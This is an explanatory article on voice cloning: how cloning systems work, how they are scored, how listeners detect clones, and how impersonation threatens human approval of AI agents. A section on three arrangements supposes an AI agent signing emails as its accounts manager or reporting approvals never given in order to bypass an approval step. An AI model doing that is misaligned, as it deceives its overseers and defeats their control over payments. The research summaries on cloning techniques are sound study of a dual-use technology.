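# Voice cloning and the impersonation of trusted people by machines

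## What is voice cloning, and who counts as an overseer?

Voice cloning is the use of software to produce new speech that sounds like a particular real person. From a recording of someone talking, a cloning system can generate sentences the person never said, in a voice that friends or colleagues may mistake for theirs. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the name probably comes from the speech researcher Yamagishi and his collaborators, whose 2012 work gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak. Impostors can now use the same technology to phone a victim in the voice of a relative or employer. Voice cloning may also matter for AI systems that act on spoken instructions, since an instruction in a trusted person's voice could come from someone else.

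Two kinds of software can clone a voice. Text-to-speech turns written words into spoken audio, while voice conversion turns one person's speech, live or recorded, into the same utterance in another person's voice. Builders can add a new voice to a text-to-speech system by including recordings of that person in its training data. A user can also give the finished system a short sample to imitate, with no retraining. This is called zero-shot cloning, and King calls it the most prevalent approach, at least in research publications. Typical systems steer the output with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a speaker sounds, whatever the words.

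Researchers disagree about what the term "voice cloning" covers. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey that set out to standardise the vocabulary, limits it to text-to-speech systems that adapt to a new speaker, and excludes voice conversion. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) does the same. Others use the term for any technology that imitates a speaker's characteristics. The narrow definition helps engineers compare methods, but the broad one is better for discussing impersonation, because someone answering the telephone cannot tell which kind of software is producing the voice. The two kinds have also become so similar that some systems now perform both text-to-speech and voice conversion.

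Voice cloning has many honest uses, so some honest callers speak through a machine. People who expect to lose their speech can record themselves beforehand and keep talking in their own voice through a device, a service that some companies already sell. Studios can dub an actor into another language without changing the voice, and a narrator can let a clone read an audiobook. Voice conversion can also hide a speaker's identity or accent, which King mentions as a product for call-centre workers.

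### What a clone is not

A voice clone is meant to sound like one chosen individual, whereas a generic synthetic voice, such as that of a satellite-navigation device, is meant to be clear and pleasant. Even a generic voice usually comes from a real person, whose family might well recognise it. Classical text-to-speech systems have a small, fixed set of speakers, and in commercial products these are professional actors recorded in a studio. The distinction can fail with voice anonymisation software, which disguises speakers to protect their privacy. The resulting voice should match no known person, but King points out that some of these systems pick a real individual from a database, which is impersonation.

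An edited recording consists of things the person did say, cut, rearranged or stripped of context. The forger can use only words that were recorded, and cannot use the result to answer an unexpected question. Speech-editing software makes the distinction between editing and cloning less clear, because it lets a user change words in a transcript and then generates the new words in the speaker's voice. A mostly genuine recording may therefore contain a second or two of cloned speech. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) covers both with the term "digital replica", which it applies to recordings "digitally created or manipulated" to depict someone realistically but falsely. That makes sense for a law about the person depicted, who suffers much the same wrong either way.

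A human mimic produces real speech with their own vocal tract. Mimicry takes talent, and even a good mimic can do only certain voices. Cloning requires a recording instead of talent. An impostor who has studied how the target talks can combine the two methods by imitating the target's phrasing and timing while voice conversion software makes the voice sound like the target's.

### Why a voice has passed for proof of identity

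For nearly all of history, a person's voice came only from that person's body. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) explains why voices differ. The vibration of the vocal folds sets the pitch, the shape and size of the vocal tract strengthen some frequencies over others, and learned habits of speech add further differences. Babies less than three days old already prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's. In adults, the brain registers a voice as familiar within roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. For this reason, psychologists call the voice an "auditory face."

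That speed helps explain why the proof is informal. A listener recognises the caller as their brother without deciding to carry out a check, and before they could wonder whether it is really him.

Security engineers have a more formal scheme, in which a person proves their identity by something they are, have or know. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this scheme and adds that all three rest on a single embodied identity that "resists cloning". A voice, like a face or a fingerprint, counts as something a person is. A thief can steal a phone or learn a password, but bodily traits seemed to stay with their owner, an assumption that is no longer safe for the voice.

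American courts also trust people to recognize familiar voices. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who wants a jury to hear a recording can authenticate it by calling a witness who knows the voice and identifies the speaker. The rule governs only whether the jury hears the recording, and jurors can still disbelieve it. Wexler, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court*, argue that cloning has made this trust untenable. They propose adding the word "may" to the rule so that a judge could exclude a recording when other evidence shows it is fake.

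People have never recognized voices perfectly. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, listeners identify famous voices better from longer recordings, and do worse with familiar voices when the sound is filtered or the speaker disguises their voice. A telephone line filters the sound, and an urgent call may be short. A familiar voice was probably still good enough as informal proof of identity because it was hard to imitate a particular person's voice on demand. Other signs of identity, such as the number on the screen, can also mislead. Caller-ID spoofing makes a call display a number that is not the caller's own, which can seem to confirm what the voice suggests.

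### Three questions that a call raises

A listener who recognises a caller tends to decide three things at once: who is speaking, whether the speech is real, and whether the speaker has the authority to order what they are asking for. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A mimic who phones an accounts office posing as the finance director uses real human speech but is the wrong person. If the director has lost her speech and uses a clone of her own voice, a machine generates every sound, yet she is still the one speaking and her instruction counts. If someone plays a recording of her approving last month's payment, the voice and words are hers, but she isn't ordering anything today. The director may also make the call herself, in her own voice, and ask for a transfer that company rules forbid her to approve alone.

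Engineers have separate tools for the first two questions. Speaker verification software checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A fake-speech detector checks whether a machine generated or altered the speech. An impostor's clone is partly an attempt to get past speaker verification, and King says that verification systems need a detector alongside them because such attacks can be highly effective. Even a perfect detector would still miss the mimic and flag the director with the cloned voice.

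Neither tool has anything to do with authority. In computer security, authentication means establishing who someone is, and authorisation means establishing what they may do. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser, email or the telephone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that work done by agents needs both authentication and authorisation, like any other work done online, and that these become harder to provide as agents take longer chains of actions.

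A second-channel check can also establish who is making a request, without anyone having to judge the voice. It confirms the request through a separate route that the requester did not supply, such as ringing the director back on the number in the staff directory to ask about a transfer requested in her name. If she knows nothing about the transfer, the check has exposed the false request, however convincing the voice was. Even if she confirms it, someone still has to know whether she is authorized to order the transfer.

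### The overseer

An overseer is a person with the authority to instruct an AI system, approve its actions or stop it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent checks the invoices against the orders and prepares the bank transfers. It sends small payments by itself, but the accounts manager must approve any payment above a set amount, which makes the manager an overseer.

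This is an ordinary way to run such a system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the closest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent asks before significant steps such as any payment. At the third, which is the accounts manager's level, the agent asks only at critical points, such as when a payment exceeds a predefined amount. At the loosest, a person observes and may audit the agent's actions afterwards. IMDA recommends that organisations require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because nobody can watch everything an agent does at scale. That is sensible, but it means that a forged approval would do the most damage at the very steps that require an overseer's approval.

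The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The everyday sense of "overseer" is wider and includes a private person who tells an AI assistant to book a train ticket.

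Rank alone does not give someone this kind of authority. A chief executive with no assigned role in the payments system is not its overseer, even if everyone in the building knows their voice. The accounts manager may have the authority to approve a large transfer but not to raise the threshold above which the agent must ask. Sometimes no single person has enough authority. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, so one person's voice should not be enough, even if it is genuine. The requirement has exceptions for some law-enforcement and border uses.

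### Three arrangements

Impersonation can involve AI systems in three ways, which differ in who does the deceiving and who or what is deceived.

In the most familiar case, a person uses a clone to deceive another person. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, gives the examples of a scammer who poses as a relative in distress and one who clones a chief executive's voice to make an employee pay a fake invoice. Both are forms of voice phishing, which means deceiving someone by telephone or voice message into giving money, information or access. An AI system can be involved indirectly. If a caller with the chief executive's voice persuades an accounts manager to approve a transfer, the AI payments agent that the manager oversees receives a genuine approval, and checking the manager's voice would not catch the fraud.

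A person may also use a cloned voice to give orders to an AI system with no human listening. The impostor speaks as the accounts manager, and the agent has to obey or refuse. The clone can affect that decision only if the system uses the sound of the voice. A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and answers in speech directly, so the sound reaches it. Other systems first turn speech into text and pass only the words to the model, so a clone works no better than any other voice unless separate software verifies the speaker.

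Finally, an AI system may itself take on the voice or identity of a person, possibly its own overseer. It can do this without audio, for example by signing an email with the manager's name or reporting an approval the manager never gave. This differs from ordinary fraud because the AI system, rather than a person, chose the impersonation. A criminal who has an AI agent telephone pensioners in a grandson's voice is still committing ordinary fraud, with a more automated tool. But an agent with a legitimate task that poses as the manager to get past an approval step does so without its overseer having asked for it.

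An overseer can be deceived by a cloned voice or have their own voice cloned. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of the harms that speech generators cause, distinguishes people deceived by a synthetic voice from people whose voices are taken or who seem to say words they never said. The accounts manager might believe a false call. An impostor might instead copy the manager's voice, in which case the manager may hear about the order only after the money has gone.

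The evidence for the three arrangements differs greatly in strength. Impostors have used voice clones against people, though in many cases the only evidence that the voice was cloned may be the victim's impression of it. For orders given to AI systems in a stolen voice, and for AI systems that pose as their own overseers, much more of the argument rests on tests and on inference from how the systems work. Findings about one arrangement also don't always apply to the others. A clone that fools a man's mother may fail against a payments agent that doesn't use the sound of a voice, but that agent may still obey anyone who reaches it with the right words.

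## How does a machine learn to speak in one person's voice?

A computer stores sound as a long list of numbers. A microphone picks up changes in air pressure, and the computer records measurements of them, called samples, often 24,000 times a second for speech. A single sample contains almost no information about who is talking, because the pitch and resonance of a voice are patterns that run across hundreds of samples.

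A spectrogram makes those patterns visible. Software produces one by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices and measuring how much energy each slice has in each frequency band. On a chart with time running from left to right, a deep voice shows up as closely spaced stripes, a vowel as a few strong bands and an "s" as a smear of energy at high frequencies. A system that can generate a convincing spectrogram of a new sentence can already reproduce much of what makes a speaker recognizable, but it still has to turn the chart back into sound.

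### From a recording to a clone

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system made of three neural networks, which the researchers trained separately. The system is now out of date, but its parts are easy to tell apart.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. Jia and colleagues trained it on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, labelled by speaker but not transcribed. They adjusted the network until recordings of the same person produced similar embeddings, whatever the person was saying, and recordings of different people produced dissimilar ones. This training method comes from speaker verification software, which checks a person's identity by voice.

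The software converts the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and feeds them to the synthesizer along with the embedding. From these the synthesizer predicts a spectrogram of the sentence in the target's voice. Each slice of the spectrogram has 80 frequency bands and a new one begins every 12.5 milliseconds, so the synthesizer predicts 6,400 numbers for each second of speech, about a quarter as many as the finished sound contains.

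The vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio samples. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency band is but not the exact shape of the sound wave, so the vocoder has to fill in plausible detail. Jia and colleagues used WaveNet, which predicts each sample from the ones before it. This produces good sound but is slow, because each second of audio takes thousands of predictions in a row.

This system's cloning is zero-shot, since the encoder needs only a few seconds of a new person's speech. The alternative is to retrain the model on recordings of the target. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* and found that retraining made the speech sound slightly more natural and slightly more like the target, but took longer and used more memory.

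### Scoring a clone

Developers seldom test whether a cloned voice fools people who know the speaker. They usually report how similar the clone is to the speaker's voice, how many words come out wrong, and how listeners rate the result.

For similarity, a speaker verification network computes one embedding, *a*, from the real recording and another, *b*, from the clone. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

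$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two embeddings can range from −1 to 1, and is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Many papers multiply it by 100, but a score of 80 doesn't mean that the clone is 80% correct or that it would deceive 80% of listeners. The score also depends on which network computes the embeddings. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the same system's clones score 0.944 on one network, 0.866 on another and 0.766 on a third. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), two widely used networks often rank competing systems differently.

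Word error rate measures whether the clone says the right words. A speech recognition program transcribes the clone, and the researchers compare the transcript with the intended text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words in the text. If a ten-word sentence comes out with one wrong word and one missing, the rate is 20%. For Chinese, researchers count characters instead. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the recogniser is a program called Whisper. Whisper's own mistakes also raise the clone's error rate.

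A low error rate doesn't show that a clone sounds like the person it copies. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that clones are easier to understand in noise than the people they copy. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* reports that pushing too hard for a low error rate consistently made the speech less natural and expressive.

Listener ratings are closer to what matters in a telephone call. In a typical test, people rate a recording's naturalness or its similarity to the speaker from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a "mean opinion score". Some tests instead ask whether one recording sounds more natural than another, on a scale from −3 to 3. The panels are often small, as with *SemaVoice* (2026), for which 12 people rated 20 utterances.

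Jia and colleagues found that a cloned voice can sound nearly as natural as real speech and still be distinguishable from the person it copies. For speakers absent from the training data, listeners in one test rated the clones 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.49 for real speech. For similarity, the clones scored only 3.28, against 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person and 2.25 for two different people of the same sex. The researchers concluded that the clones resembled their targets, but "not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker".

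### Continuing speech as though it were text

An embedding of 256 numbers leaves out much of what makes a person's voice distinctive. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published a system called VALL-E that works from the recording itself instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, built it on the same principle as the language models behind chatbots. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, so when given the opening of a letter, it continues in the same style. VALL-E likewise continues a short recording in the speaker's voice.

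The machine has to turn speech into a sequence of discrete pieces, or tokens. VALL-E does this with a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress sound and restore it. The codec reduces 24,000 samples a second to 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens. Each token is an entry from a different "codebook" of 1,024 standard patterns. The first codebook gives a rough description of the frame, and each later one describes what the earlier ones missed. Wang and colleagues found that the early codebooks carry broad properties such as the speaker's identity, while the later ones add fine detail.

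A three-second recording therefore becomes 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 tokens. Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the tokens need 6,000 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the original samples at 16 bits each. This encoding makes the sequence short enough for a language model to handle.

Wang and colleagues then trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 readers. It learns the probability of a table of new tokens, *C*, given the phonemes of the text, *x*, and the tokens of the short recording, *C̃*:

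$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}) = \prod_{t} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1}, \tilde{c}_{:,1}, x) \; \prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid c_{:,<j}, x, \tilde{C})$$

The left-hand product covers the first codebook. One model chooses these tokens frame by frame, basing each choice on the text, the recording and the tokens it has already produced. The right-hand product covers the other seven codebooks. A second model fills these in one codebook at a time, choosing the tokens for all frames at once. Three seconds of new speech therefore take 225 successive choices by the first model and seven passes by the second. The codec then turns the tokens back into sound.

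VALL-E takes the words from the text and most of the voice from the recording. When Wang and colleagues withheld the recording from the model that produces the first codebook, the word error rate stayed at 5.9%, but similarity to the speaker dropped from 0.585 to 0.236. On the same test, an earlier system, YourTTS, scored 0.337 for similarity, and real recordings of the same speaker scored 0.754. VALL-E also copies the emotion and the echo of the room, since the tokens contain these too.

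Because VALL-E chose tokens one by one, it sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced these errors by discarding any token that had come up too often in the last few frames and drawing again from a wider range of tokens. In one test the error rate fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, about the same as for real recordings.

### From noise to speech

Flow matching generates speech without choosing tokens in sequence. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) used it in *Voicebox*, a system from Meta, to train a network to fill in hidden parts of recordings from the remaining audio and the text. To clone a voice, a user supplies a recording of the target and the text of a new sentence, and the network generates that sentence as if it were a missing part of the recording.

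The network fills the gap by gradually turning random noise into speech. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) sets out the mathematics. Let *x*₀ be noise and *x*₁ the spectrogram of real speech. Leaving out a very small constant, training uses mixtures of the two:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The mixture goes from pure noise at *t* = 0 to pure speech at *t* = 1. The direction from noise to speech is *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the network learns to predict that direction from the mixture, the text and the visible part of the recording. Training reduces the squared error of the prediction in the hidden part. To produce new speech, the system starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict a direction and takes a small step in that direction.

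Each step improves the whole sentence at once, so a longer sentence doesn't need more steps. Le and colleagues report that Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E. Its error rate was 1.9%, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E, and its similarity score was 0.681, compared with 0.580. Chen and colleagues object that such systems must fix the length of each sound in advance, which can make the rhythm less natural.

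### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems combine the two methods. They generate speech piece by piece, as VALL-E does, but some predict continuous values instead of picking tokens from a codebook. Codebooks lose information. When Chen and colleagues merely compressed and restored real recordings, similarity fell from 0.779 to 0.715. According to *FireRedTTS3* (2026), avoiding this loss helps its clones stay closer to the target.

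Developers mostly compare their systems on a benchmark called Seed-TTS-Eval, which has an English set, a Chinese set and a set of difficult Chinese sentences. Each system is given about three seconds of speech from someone absent from its training data and has to speak a given text in that voice, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026). The table gives averages over all three sets. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (October 2026) has the lowest error rate, while dots.tts still has the highest average similarity.

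| System | Average error rate | Average similarity (× 100) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 4.07% | 71.4 | *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* |
| Seed-TTS | 3.65% | 77.8 | *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* |
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.07% | 74.5 | *FireRedTTS3* |
| dots.tts | 2.95% | 79.2 | *dots.tts Technical Report* |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 2.51% | lower than dots.tts | *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* |

*PilotTTS* (2026) reports an even higher similarity on the English set, 0.815, compared with a best score of 0.772 in the JoyAI-Voice comparison.

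Small differences between these systems mean little, partly because the developers publish the figures themselves and the figures don't always agree. The basic version of dots.tts has an average error rate of 2.92% in its own report and 3.14% in FireRedTTS3's. MiniMax-Speech, a commercial system, has an English similarity score of 69.2 in FireRedTTS3's report and 73.8 in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS's. These discrepancies are larger than some of the gaps between competitors.

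A system can also do better in one column and worse in the other. In the comparison from *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, Qwen3-TTS makes very few errors, but does so by giving each speaker a clean, studio-like voice that is less like the real one. The paper's own system copies the recording more faithfully, including its acoustic quirks, but sometimes adds words that aren't in the text. An audiobook producer would probably prefer the clean voice, while on a telephone call the quirks might make an impostor more believable.

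### What "human parity" meant

Chen and colleagues claimed that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity", meaning that its clones matched or beat real recordings on word errors, naturalness and listeners' ratings of similarity. They tested it on two collections of read English, and noted that their conclusion rests only on those. Twenty native speakers of American English rated 40 test cases from one collection and 60 from the other.

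In the audiobook collection, the clones scored 4.61 for similarity, while real recordings of the same speakers scored only 4.13. This is probably because raters compared both the clone and the real speech with the recording the clone was made from. Jia and colleagues, who used the same collection, noticed that readers changed their tone from passage to passage and sometimes put on a voice of the opposite sex. A clone that stays close to one recording can therefore score higher than a real recording in which the reader is voicing a different character.

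Verification software rated the clones less favorably than listeners did, giving them a similarity of 0.643, against 0.779 for real speech. Listeners' ratings also changed when the system had a longer recording to copy. In the collection with more varied accents, clones made from a three-second recording scored 4.42 or 4.47, depending on the version, and real speech scored 4.47. With ten seconds, the clones scored 3.95 or 4.26 and real speech scored 4.74. VALL-E 2 may handle long recordings badly, or raters may notice more differences when they have more to compare.

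In this test, human parity meant that a small panel listening to short passages of read speech could not reliably rate the clones below real recordings. No friends or relatives of the speakers took part, and nobody held a conversation with a clone.

### Cloning a voice live

An impostor who uses text-to-speech on a call has to supply text for every reply, which causes pauses. With live voice conversion, the impostor just talks and can answer an unexpected question at normal speed.

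The software has to keep the words and replace the timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. This is hard to do quickly, according to *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025). Many systems extract the words with a speech recogniser, which adds delay. Others try to separate the words from the voice directly, but traces of the original speaker can remain. Guo and colleagues used a slower conversion system to make pairs of matching recordings in different voices, then trained a fast system to convert one into the other. It has a delay of 77.1 milliseconds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RT-VC*, instead describe speech by the movements of the vocal tract, and report a delay of 61.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

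The software must collect a chunk of speech before converting it, and the conversion then adds to the delay. *MeanVC* (2025) collects 160 milliseconds of speech and takes 51.52 milliseconds to process it, for a total delay of 211.52 milliseconds. Some systems also wait for the next sound, because it affects how a person pronounces the current one. *TVTSyn* (2026) avoids this look-ahead, which adds 140 milliseconds in one competing system.

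A system that takes longer than a second to process a second of speech falls further behind as the call goes on. MeanVC needs about a third of a second for each second of speech on a single processor core. The TVTSyn paper reports a delay of 79 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 132 on an ordinary one, and describes both as fast enough for live use. But by its own figures, the ordinary processor takes 1.2 seconds for each second of speech, so it could not keep up with a long call.

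Delays have kept falling in 2026. *Zero-VC* (2026) processes speech in frames of 20 milliseconds with no look-ahead, while comparable systems wait 40 to 60 milliseconds. Computation adds only about one millisecond on a server processor. Listeners rated its similarity to the target voice at 3.88 out of 5, higher than for the slower systems in the comparison. *X-VC* (2026) uses a larger window of surrounding speech to keep the voice steady from one chunk to the next, and still runs live. These figures exclude the delay of a telephone network, but someone on the other end would probably attribute a delay of a fifth of a second to the connection.

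### Conversation without a script

Speech-to-speech models can in principle produce the replies as well as the voice, so that nobody has to type or talk. Wang and colleagues use the term in an older, narrower sense, for systems such as AudioLM, which continued a recording without any text and so gave the user no direct control over the words. Whether such a system preserves a voice depends on its tokens. AudioLM used codec tokens, which keep the speaker's identity, while an early system called GSLM used tokens that discard it and scored only 0.126 for speaker similarity.

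A conversational model that receives a caller's speech as tokens that preserve the sound of the voice has the information it needs to imitate the caller, and may do so unless its developers prevent it. OpenAI observed GPT-4o doing this unintentionally during testing.

### Are three seconds enough?

Newspapers, security companies and consumer advice pages often say that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, which overstates the research behind the claim.

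Jia and colleagues tested recordings of different lengths in 2018. Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three, but did not improve with longer recordings. They attributed this limit to the small embedding, which could not hold the extra information in a longer recording. Wang and colleagues chose three-second recordings for VALL-E in January 2023, and the press repeated the figure within days. In an article for the technology site Synced, He (2023) wrote that the system required "only a 3-second sample recording".

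The claim that criminals can clone a voice from three seconds of speech comes largely from a security company. For McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), researchers used a free online tool to clone a colleague's voice from "three to four seconds" of speech, and estimated an 85% match. They judged the match themselves, on a scale that counted 85% or more as high likeness. McAfee's press release gave the recording's length as "just three seconds". Entrepreneur later told readers that criminals can clone a voice from three seconds "with 85% accuracy", although the figure was an estimate of likeness and not a measured accuracy rate. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) states that three seconds are enough and cites confirmation by the company's own researchers.

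The claim is true in one sense. Every system in the table above worked from about three seconds of speech, and the scores show that the results resemble the speakers. Listening experiments such as *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* have found that strangers also often accept clones.

A ten-second recording works better than a three-second one, raising VALL-E 2's similarity on the accented speech from 0.447 to 0.558. Part of that rise comes from the measure itself, since real speech also scored higher against a longer recording. But a longer recording also contains more of the person's way of speaking. Three seconds hold perhaps eight or nine words in a single mood, so the model has to predict how the person would say everything else based on the other speakers it was trained on.

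Neither the benchmark nor McAfee's rating tests whether a clone can fool someone who knows the speaker. The listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not know the speakers either, and the study notes that the same clones may be less convincing to people who do. People learn how a familiar voice varies. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, participants sorted expressive recordings by speaker. Those who knew the voices typically heard two people, while those who didn't heard nine. A mother has heard thousands of hours of her son's speech, so she may notice an odd laugh or vowel that a verification network would accept.

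Someone who knows a voice well might also be easier to fool, because they are used to hearing it change with illness, tiredness or a bad line and may explain away a clone's small errors. Familiar listeners do make mistakes. *Flexible voices* describes an experiment in which people could barely recognise acquaintances who spoke in falsetto, even after 15 seconds. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a few seconds of public audio can put someone at risk, but ratings by strangers or software don't measure how often that person's family would be fooled.

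### What remains hard

Emotion is difficult because a clone tends to take its mood from the recording. VALL-E preserved anger when the recording was angry, but this helps only if the forger has a suitable recording, and a cheerful voicemail greeting is a poor guide to how the same person sounds when frightened. McAfee's researchers found in 2023 that some tools had trouble conveying the right emotion for a sentence, though others added convincing breaths and stutters. Newer systems offer more control over expression, but a generic frightened voice may still not sound like that particular person when afraid.

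Habits of speech are harder to copy than timbre. When Wang and colleagues ran VALL-E twice on the same text and recording, one version stressed the word "must" and the other did not. Both were plausible, but the speaker might have said the sentence differently. McAfee found that people with an unusual pace or rhythm were harder to clone. The words themselves come from the script, not the voice model. If the script has a son say "Mum" when he always uses his mother's first name, a perfect copy of his voice will make the mistake sound stranger. Voice conversion has a similar weakness, because much of the timing and phrasing comes from the impostor.

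How well a system clones a regional accent depends heavily on its training data. The encoder that Jia and colleagues built was trained only on North American speakers, and their clones of British speakers sometimes had the wrong accent. VALL-E also did worse on varied accents than on audiobooks. But McAfee produced a near match for an Australian voice after extra training, so an accent is no protection if the training data includes enough of it. Speakers of dialects with few recordings are probably harder to clone, and whoever writes the text also has to get the dialect's words and grammar right.

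Long conversations remain the least tested, since most published scores come from isolated sentences. VALL-E's training clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds, whereas a ten-minute call would come to 45,000 frames, or 360,000 tokens. A system can keep the sequences short by generating each reply separately, but the pitch, accent or mood may then shift between replies, which single-sentence benchmarks would not detect. An impostor can avoid most of these problems by leaving a brief voicemail.

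## Can listeners tell a cloned voice from the real one?

In most listening experiments, as with a voicemail, the listener hears a few seconds of speech and cannot reply. Some researchers ask whether a human or a machine produced the speech, and others ask whether two recordings come from the same person. A listener may notice that a slightly robotic clone is machine-made and still recognise it as a sister's voice.

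Listeners who don't know the speaker do little better than guessing in some experiments with recent commercial software, and moderately better in others. Researchers have hardly tested people who do know the speaker.

### An early test

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people, about half in English and half in Mandarin. For each language, they used recordings of one woman reading 50 sentences, and fakes of the same sentences made by a text-to-speech system trained on her voice. One group of listeners heard 20 clips, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or fake. They were right 70% of the time. They caught 73% of the fakes but also mistook 32% of the real clips for fakes.

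Another group heard the real and fake versions of a sentence together and picked out the fake 86% of the time. The fakes evidently contained audible flaws, which listeners noticed more easily when they could compare the two versions. But as the researchers acknowledge, someone who receives a suspicious call is unlikely to have a real recording of the same words.

When Mai and colleagues averaged many people's answers to each clip, a randomly chosen fake ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip about 96% of the time, compared with 74% for individual answers. Individuals seem to have picked up weak cues that their own errors mostly obscured. They couldn't say what the cues were. They mentioned pauses, intonation and pronunciation whether their answers were right or wrong, and replaying a clip did not make them more accurate.

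These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers said their speech system was already an older one, and they expected better systems to be harder to detect.

### Same person, or real person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested the two judgements separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and recruited 604 listeners online.

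About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one was a clone (the paper's summary rounds this to about 80%).

To check that listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything, the researchers also paired each speaker with the person in the collection whose voice was most similar, according to speaker embeddings. The median for those pairs was only 11%, so a clone was much easier to mistake for its target than the closest real voice among more than 200 people. The clones were still imperfect, since 59% of listeners matched every real pair but only 27% matched every pair that included a clone.

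The remaining 300 listeners heard clips one at a time, half of them clones, and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly labeled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips made the task slightly easier.

The first result probably matters more to an impostor, because people answering the phone usually wonder who is calling and may never consider whether the caller is a machine.

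### Sensitivity and bias

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, from Queen Mary University of London and University College London, found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real voices to be human. The first figure means little without the second, because listeners also failed to recognise many real voices as human.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports an experiment in which 50 British listeners heard 40 real speakers and clones of the same 40 people. The researchers made each clone with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of the person's speech. Each voice spoke one sentence, and a clone never spoke the same sentence as its original.

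Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is how well a listener can tell real voices from clones, and bias is how readily the listener gives one answer rather than the other, whatever the voice. The theory assumes that each voice gives an impression of being more or less human, and that the listener answers "human" whenever the impression is strong enough. The impressions from real voices and from clones each form a bell curve. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias depends on how strong an impression the listener requires before answering "human".

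Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, give the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of real voices that listeners call human, and *F* the share of clones that they call human. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity in the Queen Mary experiment is then:

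$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = z(0.62) - z(0.58) \approx 0.305 - 0.202 \approx 0.10$$

The bias, *c*, is:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.305 + 0.202) \approx -0.25$$

A *d′* of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the voices apart, and a *d′* of 1 means that an unbiased listener would be right about 69% of the time. The negative *c* means that listeners leaned towards answering "human". Lavan and colleagues calculated the scores for each listener and averaged them, which gave the same sensitivity, 0.10, and a bias of −0.29. The sensitivity was not significantly different from zero.

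The listeners correctly identified about 62% of the real voices and 42% of the clones. The set contained equal numbers of each, so their overall accuracy was (62 + 42) / 2 = 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.
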